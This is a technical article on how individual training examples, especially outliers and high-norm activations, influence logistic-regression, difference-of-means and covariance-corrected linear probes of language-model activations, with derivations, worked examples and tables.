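In linear regression, high leverage identifies an unusual input. In logistic regression, it does not reliably identify unusually long activations in a probe's training set, because leverage contains the factor p(1 − p), where p is the fitted probability, and this factor is close to zero whenever the probe is confident. *The LOGISTIC Procedure*, documentation for the widely used statistics package SAS, warns that leverage is a poor indicator of how extreme an input is when the fitted probability is below about 0.1 or above about 0.9. Many of a good probe's training examples have fitted probabilities in those ranges.

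*Logistic Regression Diagnostics* (Pregibon, 1981) developed ways to find the observations that most affect a logistic fit and demonstrated them on 39 tests of whether a deep breath narrowed the blood vessels in the fingers. A SAS worked example lists the results for all 39 cases, using the logarithms of the rate and volume of air intake as inputs. Case 32, in which the vessels did not narrow, has a log rate of −3.51, while no other case is below −0.92. Yet its leverage is the smallest of all, at 0.000022. Leverage in logistic regression includes the factor p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of narrowed vessels. For case 32, p is about one in two million, so this factor is almost zero.

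To find such cases, one can divide the leverage by p(1 − p). The quotient is a weighted distance from the centre of the data, and the University of Vermont's *Diagnostics for Logistic Regression* recommends it as the better measure of outlying inputs. It is about 41 for case 32, roughly five times the next largest value, but only 1.2 for case 31, which has the highest leverage in the dataset (0.246).

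The extreme value is probably a misprint. The original table gives a rate of 0.03 for case 32, but the original plots indicate 0.30, according to rpanel's *vasoconstriction*, the help page for a copy of the dataset. Deleting the case changes each logistic-regression coefficient by only a few millionths of its standard error, but it turns the difference-of-means direction fitted to the same 39 cases by about 16 degrees. An input with low leverage can therefore still be an outlier, and an outlier that barely affects one probe can greatly affect the other.

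An example with low leverage can strongly influence the logistic probe too. Leverage includes the factor p(1 − p), which is equally small for scores of 7 and −7, so a confidently misclassified example can have very low leverage and a residual close to 1. The two most influential cases in the breathing data, 4 and 18, are less extreme. The vessels narrowed in both cases, although the model gave this a probability of only 7 and 11 percent. Their leverages are 0.087 and 0.095, close to the average of 0.077. By the Newton estimate, deleting case 4 raises both slopes by about one standard error, which makes w 37 percent longer but turns it by only about 0.2 degrees. A mislabelled example also mainly affects the length of a difference-of-means probe.

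Pregibon's measures combine residual and leverage, which avoids both problems. One of them, which SAS calls C, equals

C = r²h/(1 − h)², where r = (y − p)/√(p(1 − p)).

The quantity r is the Pearson residual. Substituting the Newton estimate shows that, without a penalty, C is the sum of the squared changes in the training scores, each weighted by p(1 − p). Movement in directions that hardly affect any training example therefore adds little to C. Ying and colleagues similarly discounted such movement by weighting directions by their variance when comparing probes. C is 1.29 for case 4, 0.98 for case 18, and no more than about 0.2 for any other case. It is practically zero for case 32.

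### Computing the influence of every example

Pregibon described the diagnostics as essentially free once the model is fitted. SAS and statsmodels report them for unpenalised fits, which usually do not exist when a probe has more coordinates than examples. For a penalised probe, one can compute them directly:

1. Fit the probe until the gradient is practically zero. The derivation assumes a minimum, and early stopping leaves an error in every estimate. Keep the centring, the scaling and λ from this fit.

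2. Compute the fitted probability pᵢ, the residual yᵢ − pᵢ and the weight vᵢ = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) of each example. If there is an unpenalised intercept, compute m and subtract it from all the activations.

3. Form H and factorise it once. With 4,096 coordinates, it has about 17 million entries and takes up 134 megabytes in double precision, which is no problem for an ordinary computer. For larger activations, Koh and Liang solve the linear systems with conjugate gradients, an iterative method that only needs products of H with a vector.

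4. Compute the leverages and the Newton estimates Δᵢ. When there are fewer examples than coordinates, a smaller matrix is sufficient for the leverages. Let A have the rows √vᵢ(xᵢ − m), and let K = AAᵀ. The leverages are the diagonal entries of K(K + λI)⁻¹, plus vᵢ/V for the intercept. For 500 prompts, K has only 500 rows.

5. Rank the examples by the effect of interest, and refit the probe without those at the top.

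*RAPTOR* selects λ on validation data separately for each model, layer and concept, so influence scores from different layers may differ partly because λ differs. Deleting an example might also change the selected λ, an effect the formulas leave out. If the software averages the loss over the examples, removing one example while keeping the penalty setting constant multiplies λ by (n − 1)/n. To first order, this adds the same vector, λH⁻¹w/n, to every deletion effect.

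The appropriate ranking depends on the use of the probe. For steering, one can use the length of Δᵢ or the angle by which it turns w, both in raw coordinates. For a particular new prompt z, one can use the change in its score,

−(yᵢ − pᵢ)[1/V + (xᵢ − m)ᵀH⁻¹(z − m)] / (1 − hᵢ),

which includes the change in the intercept. Solving for H⁻¹(z − m) once is enough to compute this for all the training examples.

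A useful way to find wrong labels is to rank examples by self-influence, which is how much an example's own loss would increase if the probe had not been trained on it. Koh and Liang flipped 10 percent of the labels in a spam-classification dataset of 4,147 emails. They found the flipped labels faster by checking emails in order of self-influence, estimated with the first-order formula, than in order of training loss. The Newton version is r²h/(1 − h), another of Pregibon's measures, so an example scores highly only if it has both a poor fit and an influential position.

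Dorseuil and colleagues use the same quantity to predict privacy risk, meaning how easily an attacker can tell that an example was in the training set. For a linear probe on images of blood cells, the top 5 percent of examples by this score included 90 percent of the 1 percent most at risk, while the top 5 percent by training loss included 74 percent. For a probe on a frozen BERT language model, the figures were only 8 percent for the score and 11 percent for the training loss. The researchers suspect that the second probe had learned very little. The score may be less useful for a probe that barely fits its data.

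None of these measures has a universal threshold. SAS says their distributions are generally unknown and recommends plotting the values for all examples to find any that stand out.

To predict the effect of removing a group, Rubinstein and Hopkins add up the individual Newton estimates. Their error bound requires that different examples overlap little in the directions they affect, and near-duplicates violate this condition. In the dataset of ten identical activations, the Newton estimates for the two negative prompts add up to an increase of 1.11 in w. Deleting both leaves only positive prompts, so w grows without limit because there is no penalty. A penalty would keep w finite, but the sum could still greatly underestimate the change. It is therefore worth refitting the probe without the whole group when several similar prompts appear near the top of the ranking.

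## Where do the two formulas meet, and what does a covariance correction change?

With a very large L2 penalty, the logistic-regression probe becomes a multiple of the difference of means. As the penalty shrinks to zero, the probe instead approaches the direction with the widest margin, if the classes are separable. The covariance-corrected probe is related to both limits.

### The large-penalty limit

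At the minimum of the penalised loss, λw = Σⱼ (yⱼ − pⱼ)xⱼ. Each residual yⱼ − pⱼ lies between −1 and 1, so the length of the right-hand side can't exceed the summed lengths of the activations, however large λ is. As λ grows, w therefore shrinks to zero. The scores wᵀx also approach zero, and the fitted probabilities of all examples approach the same value, σ(b).

An unpenalised intercept makes the residuals add up to zero, so this common probability must be n₊/n, the share of positives. Each positive example then has the residual n₋/n and each negative one −n₊/n. Substituting these values gives

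λw ≈ (n₋/n)·n₊μ₊ − (n₊/n)·n₋μ₋ = (n₊n₋/n)(μ₊ − μ₋),

and therefore

w ≈ (n₊n₋/(nλ))·θ.

This is accurate only when λ is much larger than the data term in the Hessian. With balanced classes, that term is at most about n/4 times the largest variance along any direction. Suppose there are 500 standardised activations with 4,096 coordinates, and one direction accounts for a tenth of the total variance. The variance along it is about 410, so λ must be far above 51,000. The penalty of 10 that Bajwa and Poesio use would be far too small.

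Standardising also changes the limit. In rescaled coordinates, w is proportional to the difference of the rescaled means, which is θₖ/sₖ for coordinate k with standard deviation sₖ. Converting back to raw coordinates divides by sₖ again, giving θₖ/sₖ². This is a difference of means with a crude covariance correction that ignores correlations between coordinates.

### Influence in the large-penalty limit

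Deleting a positive example changes both θ and the factor n₊n₋/n. Subtracting the old w from the new one gives

Δᵢ = −(n₋/((n − 1)λ))·[(xᵢ − μ₊) + (n₋/n)θ].

The first term in the brackets is the class-mean deviation, as for the difference of means. The second term lies along θ and affects only the length of w. Both probes turn by exactly the same angle, because w is a multiple of θ before and after the deletion.

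In this limit, the general logistic formula gives the same answer, and the Newton estimate becomes exact. H is λI, the residual is n₋/n, the reference point m is the unweighted mean of all the activations, and the leverage is 1/n.

Without an intercept, all the fitted probabilities approach 1/2 instead, and

w ≈ (n₊μ₊ − n₋μ₋)/(2λ).

This is a multiple of θ only if the classes are the same size or the activations have been centred. Von Rütte, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2024), in *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space*, write the difference-of-means probe in this form, as a sum of activations multiplied by labels of 1 and −1. Their datasets are balanced, so the sum points along θ. However, deleting one example makes the classes unequal and changes w by −xᵢ/(2λ), which contains the raw activation instead of its deviation.

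The difference can be large. In an example with two classes of 50 activations each, θ has length 10, and one positive activation has length 102 and a deviation from its class mean of length 9. If the activation and its deviation are both perpendicular to θ, deleting the example turns the difference of means by 1.1 degrees and the uncentred logistic probe by 11.5 degrees. Most of the 11.5 degrees comes from a vector that all activations share.

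A very strong penalty can be a good choice for classification. *Classification of Heavy-tailed Features in High Dimensions* (2023) cites an earlier finding that an infinite penalty is best for two balanced Gaussian classes, with either a squared or a hinge loss. For unbalanced classes, the best penalty is finite. *Binary Classification of Gaussian Mixtures* (2020) shows that, for one family of Gaussian data, the error bound of ridge regression (least squares with an L2 penalty) approaches that of the averaging estimator as the penalty grows. Activations rarely follow such simple distributions, and a probe with a weaker penalty often detects a concept better.

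### The maximum-margin limit

Let λ approach zero on separable data. Let w = t·u, where u has length one, and let mᵢ be the distance of example i from the boundary. If every example is on the correct side, example i contributes log(1 + e^(−t·mᵢ)) to the loss. For large t, this is almost e^(−t·mᵢ), so the examples nearest the boundary dominate the sum.

With 500 examples, a direction whose smallest distance is 1 has a loss of at most 500e^(−t), while one whose smallest distance is 0.9 has a loss of at least about e^(−0.9t). The first direction is therefore better once t exceeds 10·ln 500 ≈ 62, wherever the other examples lie. A vanishing penalty lets t grow without limit, so the direction with the widest margin eventually has the lowest loss. Rosset, Zhu and Hastie prove this in *Margin Maximizing Loss Functions* for any loss that falls off quickly enough, including the logistic loss.

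Leaving out the penalty and stopping early doesn't avoid the issue. According to *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (2025), with more steps, gradient descent on the unpenalised loss approaches the same direction.

The penalty shifts influence between examples by changing their residuals. For two positive examples at distances 1 and 3 from the boundary, the residuals differ by about 1 percent when w has length 0.01. At length 1, the nearer example's residual is 5.7 times as large, and at length 10 it is almost 500 million times as large. In the limit of infinite length, the direction of w is given by a weighted sum of the support vectors, which are the examples at the minimum distance. Deleting any other example leaves this maximum-margin direction unchanged.

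The maximum-margin direction can differ from the difference of means even with only three examples. Suppose the only negative example is (−1, 0) and the positive ones are (1, 0) and (3, 4). The difference of means is (3, 2), but the maximum-margin direction is (1, 0) because it depends only on the two nearest points from opposite classes, (−1, 0) and (1, 0).

| Deleted positive example | Turn of the difference of means | Turn of the maximum-margin direction |
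|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 11.3° | 45° |
| (3, 4) | 33.7° | 0° |

The two probes rank the positive examples in opposite order, although both examples are equally far from their class mean.

### Why separability is common

A vector w separates the classes if every example's score has the right sign. A stricter requirement is that every positive example score exactly 1 and every negative one exactly −1. With the n activations as the rows of a matrix X, this requirement is a system of n linear equations in the coordinates of w. If the activations are linearly independent, which requires at least as many coordinates as examples, the system has a solution for any labels, even random ones. This is why Rosset and colleagues call separability a mild assumption in very high dimensions.

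With 500 prompts and 4,096 coordinates, a weakly penalised probe can fit even a mislabelled prompt. The prompt ends up on the side that matches its wrong label, probably close to the margin, where it has a lot of influence. A larger λ keeps the residuals more even, so the strength of the penalty partly determines which examples influence the probe most.

In high dimensions, "only the support vectors matter" may exclude hardly anyone. Hsu, Muthukumar and Xu (2020), in *On the proliferation of support vectors in high dimensions*, describe conditions under which every training example is a support vector. For separable data with equal variance in all directions, they quote a formula for the typical fraction when δ, the number of examples divided by the number of dimensions, is small:

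1 − √(2δ/π)·e^(−1/(2δ)).

For 500 examples in 4,096 dimensions, this gives 99.5 percent. That is probably too high for language models, because their activations can vary along far fewer directions than they have coordinates, as in Ying and colleagues' data.

### From the difference of means to the covariance-corrected probe

The covariance-corrected probe is

β = Σ⁻¹θ,

where Σ is the within-class covariance, the average of (x − μ)(x − μ)ᵀ with μ the mean of each example's own class. It gives less weight to directions along which members of the same class vary a lot. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) proves that β and θ point the same way only if θ is an eigenvector of Σ.

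When there are fewer examples than coordinates, Σ has no inverse. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* therefore applies the correction within the 200 principal components with the most variance. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, instead add a multiple of the identity matrix:

β = (Σ + γI)⁻¹θ.

As γ grows, this direction approaches θ. As γ shrinks, the correction becomes stronger.

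The logistic probe starts out along the same path when its penalty weakens. Begin at w = 0 with every fitted probability equal to n₊/n, and let v = n₊n₋/n². The data's pull on w is nvθ, and the Hessian is nv(Σ + vθθᵀ) + λI. One Newton step therefore gives

w = (Σ + vθθᵀ + (λ/(nv))I)⁻¹θ.

By the Sherman–Morrison identity, the term vθθᵀ changes only the length of the logistic-regression probe, so the probe has the same direction as a covariance-corrected probe with γ = λ/(nv), or 4λ/n for balanced classes. The two probes match well while the scores are small. As the scores grow, the residuals within a class become uneven and the probes diverge.

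The two formulas can agree again as λ goes to zero. If every example is a support vector, all the positives have one score and all the negatives another, so w is perpendicular to every example's deviation from its class mean. The shortest vector with this property and a given gap between the two scores points along the component of θ perpendicular to all these deviations. Sadeghi and Becker find that their probes approach the same direction as γ goes to zero when Σ is singular. If some examples are not support vectors, the two limits generally differ.

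Another link doesn't involve the penalty. If both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, logistic regression converges to the direction of Σ⁻¹θ as the dataset grows. *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization* (2026) derives this direction for Gaussian data when the scores themselves are penalized, and for any data when the loss is quadratic.

Sadeghi and Becker tested the correction on three language models, for truthfulness and sentiment. In all six combinations, detection was best when γ was near τ, the average within-class variance per coordinate. AUROC there was 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the plain difference of means. The cosine between the two directions was 0.25 to 0.46, an angle of roughly 63 to 76 degrees. Steering worked best with a much weaker correction, at γ between 10τ and 316τ.

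Too little regularisation can also make a probe's weights depend heavily on which prompts happen to be in the sample. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) analyses ridge regression, which gives the same family of directions when the target is a 0/1 label. If a principal component has standard deviation s and no real relation to the target, its unpenalised weight is typically proportional to 1/(s√n). The components that vary least can therefore get the largest weights, even when those weights are due to chance.

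One experiment fitted probes for people's birth years to 8,000 activations from Llama-2-7B, then transplanted the component along each probe from one person's activation to another's. With the unpenalised probe, the squared error between the model's predicted decade and the transplanted one was 13.7, the same as with no transplant. With a penalty of 10,000, it was 7.1.

### Influence on the covariance-corrected probe

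An example affects β through the class mean and through the covariance. Let d = xᵢ − μ₊ be the deviation of a positive example, and let π₊ = n₊/n. If we shift a small share ε of the total weight to this example, then to first order

- θ changes by ε·d/π₊,
- Σ changes by ε·(ddᵀ − Σ), and
- Σ⁻¹ changes by −ε·Σ⁻¹(ddᵀ − Σ)Σ⁻¹.

The product rule then gives the influence function of β = Σ⁻¹θ:

Σ⁻¹d/π₊ − Σ⁻¹(ddᵀ − Σ)β = β + (1/π₊ − dᵀβ)Σ⁻¹d.

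Multiplying by −1/n estimates the effect of deleting an example. For a negative example, the factor in brackets is −(1/π₋ + dᵀβ), where d is measured from the negative mean.

The standalone β term changes only the probe's length. The term Σ⁻¹d/π₊ is the influence on the difference of means, multiplied by Σ⁻¹. The remaining term, −(dᵀβ)Σ⁻¹d, comes from the covariance and is quadratic in the deviation d. Adding γI to Σ, with γ held constant, replaces Σ⁻¹ with (Σ + γI)⁻¹ and adds a term that is the same for every example.

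The factor 1/π₊ − dᵀβ is proportional to the residual of a least-squares fit to the 0/1 labels. The influence formula for the covariance-corrected probe therefore resembles the logistic one, which also multiplies a residual by an inverse matrix and a deviation. But the least-squares residual can be arbitrarily large, while a logistic residual never exceeds 1 in size. The least-squares residual also changes sign when a positive example scores more than 1/π₊ above its class average, because the example's fitted value is then greater than 1. An example far on the correct side of the boundary can thus have a large influence on the covariance-corrected probe, even though it would have almost none on a logistic probe.

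Prendergast and Smith (2019), in *Influence functions for Linear Discriminant Analysis*, derive the influence for any number of classes. Instead of the angle, they measure how much the squared correlation between the old and new scores falls. For two classes, their result is proportional to

(1/π₊ − dᵀβ)²·[dᵀΣ⁻¹d − (dᵀβ)²/(θᵀβ)].

This agrees with the derivation above. The first factor is the square of the residual factor. The second is the squared size of the part of Σ⁻¹d that does not lie along β, where size is measured by the effect on the scores. Their product can grow with the fourth power of the deviation.

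A related result concerns θᵀβ, the squared Mahalanobis distance between the class means, which measures how well the probe separates them. Campbell (1978), in *The Influence Function as an Aid in Outlier Detection in Discriminant* *Analysis*, found that an example's influence on this distance is quadratic in dᵀβ, the amount by which its score differs from its class average. The formulas above give

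θᵀβ + 2dᵀβ/π₊ − (dᵀβ)².

This is greatest at dᵀβ = 1/π₊, exactly where the example has no first-order effect on the probe's direction.

An example can therefore be far from its class mean and barely turn the probe, either because its residual factor is close to zero or because Σ⁻¹d lies nearly along β. Prendergast and Smith observed such a case in a dataset of Italian wines from three grape varieties, with 13 chemical measurements per wine. The wine farthest from the overall mean, in Mahalanobis distance, was also the most influential, but the second farthest had little influence, and the second most influential was only the fifteenth farthest. They conclude that outliers need not be influential, and vice versa.

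### What one very distant outlier does

An exact calculation shows that a single outlier can move the covariance-corrected probe only by a limited amount, even though the quadratic term suggests no limit. The movement is limited because the outlier also enlarges the covariance in its own direction.

Let S₀ be the sum of all ddᵀ before the outlier joins the data. It is n times the covariance, and this factor affects only the probe's length, so we can use β₀ = S₀⁻¹θ₀. Now add an outlier to the positive class, which then has k members, at a displacement e from the mean of the other k − 1. The difference of means becomes θ₀ + e/k, and the sum becomes S₀ + a·eeᵀ, where a = (k − 1)/k. The Sherman–Morrison identity gives the new probe:

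β = β₀ + S₀⁻¹e·(1/k − a·eᵀβ₀)/(1 + a·eᵀS₀⁻¹e).

Write e = t·u, where u has length one, and let t grow. The numerator and the denominator of the added term both grow like t², so the probe approaches a finite limit:

β → β₀ − S₀⁻¹u·(uᵀβ₀)/(uᵀS₀⁻¹u).

Taking the inner product with u gives uᵀβ₀ − uᵀβ₀ = 0, so the probe has become orthogonal to the outlier. The 1/k term from the shift of the class mean has dropped out, so in the limit the outlier's label doesn't matter either.

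In a numerical example, two classes have 50 examples each, θ₀ is (10, 0), and the coordinates are uncorrelated, each with a standard deviation of 2. The outlier is a 51st positive example in the direction (0.6, 0.8), about 53 degrees from θ₀.

| Distance of the outlier | Difference of means turns towards it by | Covariance-corrected probe turns away from it by |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9° | 5.0° |
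| 100 | 8.0° | 34.6° |
| 1,000 | 35.8° | 36.8° |
| 10,000 | 50.9° | 36.9° |

When the outlier is moderately far away, the covariance correction makes the probe more sensitive to it. When the outlier is extremely far away, the difference of means points at it, while the corrected probe stops turning at 36.9 degrees.

Running the update backwards gives an exact deletion formula. Apart from an overall change of scale, removing a positive example changes β by

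−(π₊/(n₊ − 1))·(1/π₊ − dᵀβ)Σ⁻¹d/(1 − h), where h = (n₊/(n₊ − 1))·dᵀΣ⁻¹d/n.

The factor 1/(1 − h) plays the same role as the leverage correction for logistic regression and is essential for distant outliers. In the example, it equals 25.5 at a distance of 100. An influence function computed with the outlier in the data omits this factor, so it captures only about 4 percent of the change that turns the probe back when the outlier is removed.

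## Which probe does a high-norm prompt move more?

A high-norm prompt usually moves the difference-of-means probe more than it moves the logistic-regression probe. The main exceptions are prompts on the wrong side of the logistic probe's boundary, because they can shrink or even reverse that probe.

To compare the probes, suppose a new positive example x joins the dataset. Adding an example is the reverse of deleting it, so the same formulas apply with the opposite sign. The difference of means changes by

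(x − μ₊)/(n₊ + 1),

where μ₊ and n₊ describe the positive class before the addition. Without an intercept, the first-order estimate for logistic regression is

H⁻¹(1 − p)x,

where p is the probability the old probe gives to x. Now write x = r·u, where u has length one, and let r grow while u stays fixed. The change in the difference of means grows linearly with r for every u. The logistic estimate also contains r, but its residual 1 − p depends on the score r·uᵀw, so the result depends on whether uᵀw is positive, zero or negative. In what follows, "correct side" and "wrong side" refer to the probe fitted without the new example, because refitting can move the example across the boundary.

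### Twenty points and one outlier

Place five points at each of the four corners (±1, ±1). At each corner, four labels match the sign of the first coordinate and the fifth is the opposite. Each class then has ten points. The positive class has mean (0.6, 0) and the negative class has mean (−0.6, 0), so their difference is θ = (1.2, 0).

A logistic probe with no intercept and no penalty gives the right-hand corners a probability of 0.8 and the left-hand corners 0.2. Its weights are w = (ln 4, 0) ≈ (1.386, 0). Every point has p(1 − p) = 0.16, so H = 20 × 0.16 × I = 3.2I. The two probes point the same way, and H is the same in all directions, so any difference in how they respond comes from the residual.

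The table shows both probes after the addition of one positive example. Angles are measured from the original direction.

| Added positive example | Difference of means | Logistic, first-order estimate | Logistic, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1.2, 0) | – | (1.386, 0) |
| (10, 0) | (2.05, 0), 71% longer | Longer by 0.000003 | Longer by 0.000003 |
| (60, 80) | (6.60, 7.27), 48° | No visible change | No visible change |
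| (0, 10) | (1.15, 0.91), 38° | (1.39, 1.56), 48° | (1.40, 0.25), 10° |
| (0, 100) | (1.15, 9.09), 83° | (1.39, 15.6), 85° | (1.39, 0.06), 2.6° |
| (−10, 0) | (0.24, 0), 80% shorter | (−1.74, 0), reversed | (0.034, 0), 98% shorter |
| (−100, 0) | (−7.95, 0), reversed | (−29.9, 0), reversed | (−0.027, 0), reversed |
| (−60, 80) | (−4.31, 7.27), 121° | (−17.4, 25.0), 125° | (0.91, 0.72), 38° |

### On the correct side

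Let s = r·uᵀw be the new example's score. If s is positive, the size of the first-order change is proportional to

s/(1 + eˢ).

The change rises at first because the activation gets longer, then falls because the residual shrinks exponentially. Setting the derivative to zero gives eˢ(s − 1) = 1, so the change peaks at a score of s ≈ 1.28, where the fitted probability is 0.78. At a score of 7, the change is 44 times smaller than at the peak.

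In the example, a point on the positive first axis affects w most when its length is 0.92, which is less than the length of the corner points. At that length, it makes w longer by about 0.06. A point at (10, 0) has a score of 13.9 and barely changes w, but it makes θ 71 percent longer.

An example on the correct side of the boundary can also turn θ. The point (60, 80) has a logistic score of 83 and a residual below 10⁻³⁶, so the logistic probe stays where it was, while the difference of means turns by 48 degrees. This is the largest contrast between the two methods, and it doesn't require a wrong label or any other mistake in the data.

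The peak is farther out when u is nearly perpendicular to w. At an angle of 89 degrees, the example reaches a score of 1.28 only at a length of 53, and its first-order influence grows up to that length. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction is typically within about one degree of perpendicular to w. Activations aren't random vectors, but a prompt whose activation is long for reasons unrelated to the concept may well have a score close to zero.

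### Perpendicular to the logistic probe

An example exactly perpendicular to w has a probability of 0.5 at any length. Its residual in the first-order formula therefore stays constant, and the estimated change grows linearly with the example's length, as it does for the difference of means. For an example at (0, 10), the formula predicts that w will turn by 48 degrees, compared with 38 degrees for θ. When we refit the logistic probe, w turns by only 10 degrees.

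The formula overshoots because it holds the residual at 0.5. As the second weight w₂ increases, the example's score r·w₂ rises and its residual falls. The probe stops moving when the pull of the new example equals the resistance of the other 20:

3.2·w₂ ≈ r/(1 + e^(r·w₂)).

With s = r·w₂ for the example's new score, this becomes

s(1 + eˢ) ≈ r²/3.2.

For large r, the solution s grows roughly as 2·log(r). The weight w₂ is s/r, so it shrinks roughly as log(r)/r. The refitted probe turns by 10 degrees for an example of length 10, 2.6 degrees for one of length 100, and 0.4 degrees for one of length 1,000. In the same three cases, θ turns by 38, 83 and 89 degrees.

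The same equation gives w₂² ≈ s/(3.2(1 + eˢ)), which again peaks at s ≈ 1.28, when r is about 4.3. The refitted probe then turns by 12 degrees, the most any example on this axis can turn it. For a general Hessian, the largest shift along a perpendicular direction u is approximately √(0.28·uᵀH⁻¹u). Lengthening the activation can't push the shift past this limit, but the limit is higher in directions along which the other activations barely vary.

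Short examples turn the logistic probe more than the difference of means. A positive example at (0, 1), for instance, turns the logistic probe by 6.0 degrees and the difference of means by 4.5. The rotations are equal at a length of about 2.3, or 1.6 times the length of the corner points, and the difference of means turns more beyond that length.

### On the wrong side

A positive example far on the negative side of the decision boundary has a residual close to 1. The first-order change is then almost r·H⁻¹u, which has no upper limit. Refitting changes w by a bounded amount, but this can still damage the probe severely.

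Moving the new positive point out along the negative first axis affects the two probes as follows:

- At (−3, 0), w₁ falls from ln 4 to exactly ln 2, so the logistic probe loses half its length. The difference of means loses 27 percent.
- At (−10, 0), the logistic probe loses 98 percent of its length and the difference of means 80 percent.
- At (−12, 0), the logistic probe is exactly zero. The difference of means reaches zero slightly later, at (−12.6, 0).
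- Beyond these points, both probes reverse. The difference of means grows without limit in the wrong direction, while w₁ never falls below about −0.045 and returns towards zero as the outlier moves away.

The difference-of-means vector changes more than w at (−100, 0), but the two probes are identical once scaled to length one. Both now point along (−1, 0) and rank every prompt in the wrong order, so the small size of the refitted w does not prevent this error when only the direction matters.

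The two reversal points are expected to be close, and for a logistic probe with an unpenalised intercept they coincide exactly. At w = 0, with the intercept at its best value, the negative gradient of the loss is (n₊n₋/n)θ, so the minimum is at w = 0 only if θ = 0. Because the loss is convex, the minimum otherwise satisfies wᵀθ > 0. The two fitted probes therefore always lie less than 90 degrees apart, with or without an L2 penalty. If an outlier reverses θ so that it points opposite to the old w, the refitted w must also turn by more than 90 degrees.

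One positive example makes both probes vanish if it lies at

x = μ₋ − n₊θ,

where all the quantities refer to the data without it. With 250 positive examples, its distance from the negative mean is 250 times the distance between the class means. An accidental reversal by a single prompt is therefore much less likely in a dataset of that size than in the example with 20 points.

### Wrong-side outliers in other directions

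Most wrong-side outliers do not lie directly opposite w. To see their effect, consider the loss of a very long positive example. If uᵀw is negative, the loss is at least r·|uᵀw|, so even a slightly negative value is expensive when r is large. The example therefore acts almost like a constraint,

uᵀw ≥ 0,

and the refitted probe approaches the w that minimises the loss on the other examples under this constraint.

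If the outlier is on the correct side or perpendicular to w, the old probe already satisfies the constraint, so w returns to its old value as r grows. If the outlier is on the wrong side, the probe moves until it is perpendicular to u. Treating the loss as quadratic gives the limit

w − H⁻¹u·(uᵀw)/(uᵀH⁻¹u).

This has the same form as the limit for the covariance-corrected probe, with H in place of the within-class scatter. But the covariance-corrected probe becomes perpendicular to any outlier that is far enough away, including one on the correct side.

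With the outlier at (−60, 80), the refitted logistic probe turns by 38 degrees, close to its limit of 36.9. It keeps 84 percent of its length because directions perpendicular to the outlier still carry information about the labels. When the outlier lies along (−1, 0), the only perpendicular directions are (0, ±1), which carry no information about the labels, so w shrinks to zero.

At (−60, 80), the difference of means turns by 121 degrees, over three times as far as the logistic probe. But for an example in the same direction with a moderate length of 3, at (−1.8, 2.4), the logistic probe again turns more, by 23 degrees compared with 13 for the difference of means.

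In high dimensions, a wrong-side outlier may do little harm to the logistic probe if its direction is almost perpendicular to w. With H proportional to the identity, an outlier at 91 degrees to w turns the probe by only about one degree in the limit. The same outlier can turn θ by almost 90 degrees if its norm is large enough.

### Good and bad leverage points

Statisticians call an example with unusual inputs a leverage point. The term depends only on the inputs, so a leverage point can have a low leverage h. A good leverage point fits the model well, and a bad one has a label to which the model assigns low probability. Basu, Ghosh and colleagues (2016) summarise the first-order result in *A Wald-type test statistic for testing linear hypothesis in logistic regression models*: good leverage points have bounded influence on logistic regression, while the influence of bad ones grows without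 bound as their length increases. Examples with ordinary inputs but a large residual, called vertical outliers, also have bounded influence.

Case 32 in the breathing data changed the direction of the difference of means but barely moved the logistic probe. It is a good leverage point, and the difference of means does not distinguish good leverage points from bad ones.

A high-norm example perpendicular to w is neither a good nor a bad leverage point, because its residual is 0.5 rather than close to 0 or 1. It looks like a bad leverage point under the first-order formula, which gives it unbounded influence. After refitting, however, an example with a large enough norm behaves like a good leverage point.

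### Collapse without explosion

The exact behaviour of the refitted probe agrees with two theorems from Croux, Flandre and Haesbroeck's *The Breakdown Behavior of the Maximum Likelihood Estimator* (2002). They studied unpenalised logistic regression with an intercept on overlapping classes, which no plane separates.

The first theorem states that adding a fixed number of outliers cannot make the coefficients arbitrarily large, however extreme the outliers are. The proof compares the fitted coefficients with all-zero coefficients, which give every example a probability of 0.5 and a loss of log 2, regardless of the example's length. With n original examples and m outliers, the minimum total loss is therefore at most (n + m)·log 2. Because the classes overlap, every direction leaves at least one original example on the wrong side by at least a fixed distance δ. That example's loss is at least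 δ times the length of the coefficient vector, so the fitted vector's length cannot exceed (n + m)·log 2/δ.

In the example with 20 points, δ is 1, so one added point cannot make w longer than 21·log 2 ≈ 14.6. The first-order estimate for (−100, 0) has length 29.9, so no refit could produce it.

The argument is even simpler for a penalised probe, and it does not require overlapping classes. The penalty term alone cannot exceed the loss at zero, so

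‖w‖ ≤ √(2n·log 2/λ),

where n now counts all examples, including outliers. With 501 examples and λ = 10, w cannot be longer than 8.3.

The second theorem shows that, in d dimensions, 2d well-chosen outliers can bring w arbitrarily close to zero. The construction places two outliers with opposite labels at the same distant point on each coordinate axis. A score far from zero would give one member of each pair a very large loss, so the probe has to score all these points near zero. It can do this without ruining the fit on the original data only if w is very small. For d = 4,096, the construction uses 8,192 outliers, but this is only an upper bound on the number required. A single example at x = μ₋ − n₊θ is enough if it can be placed exactly.

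Croux and colleagues warn that a collapse of the coefficients to zero is harder to notice than an explosion, because only an explosion also inflates the standard errors. They also distinguish adding outliers from replacing good examples, and cite a proof that replacing enough of the data can make the coefficients infinite. Deleting examples can also make an unpenalised probe's coefficients infinite if the remaining classes are separable.

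Adding one artificial case to the breathing data demonstrated the collapse. The vessels narrowed in the added case, and both its log inputs were equal to s. The original slopes were 5.22 and 4.63. When s was large and positive, the new case was on the correct side and did not disturb the fit. As s became strongly negative, both slopes fell towards zero, and the share of correctly classified cases approached 50 percent.

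One simulation used 1,000 datasets of 100 examples with two inputs, each with a true slope of 0.141. It then added 11 outliers whose inputs had ten times the normal variance and whose labels were the reverse of those the model generated. The average fitted slopes fell by more than 80 percent, to about 0.02, but classification accuracy on the original examples fell only from 63.8 to 59.4 percent. The weight vector can lose much of its length without an equally large loss of accuracy, because accuracy depends on the vector's direction and the threshold.

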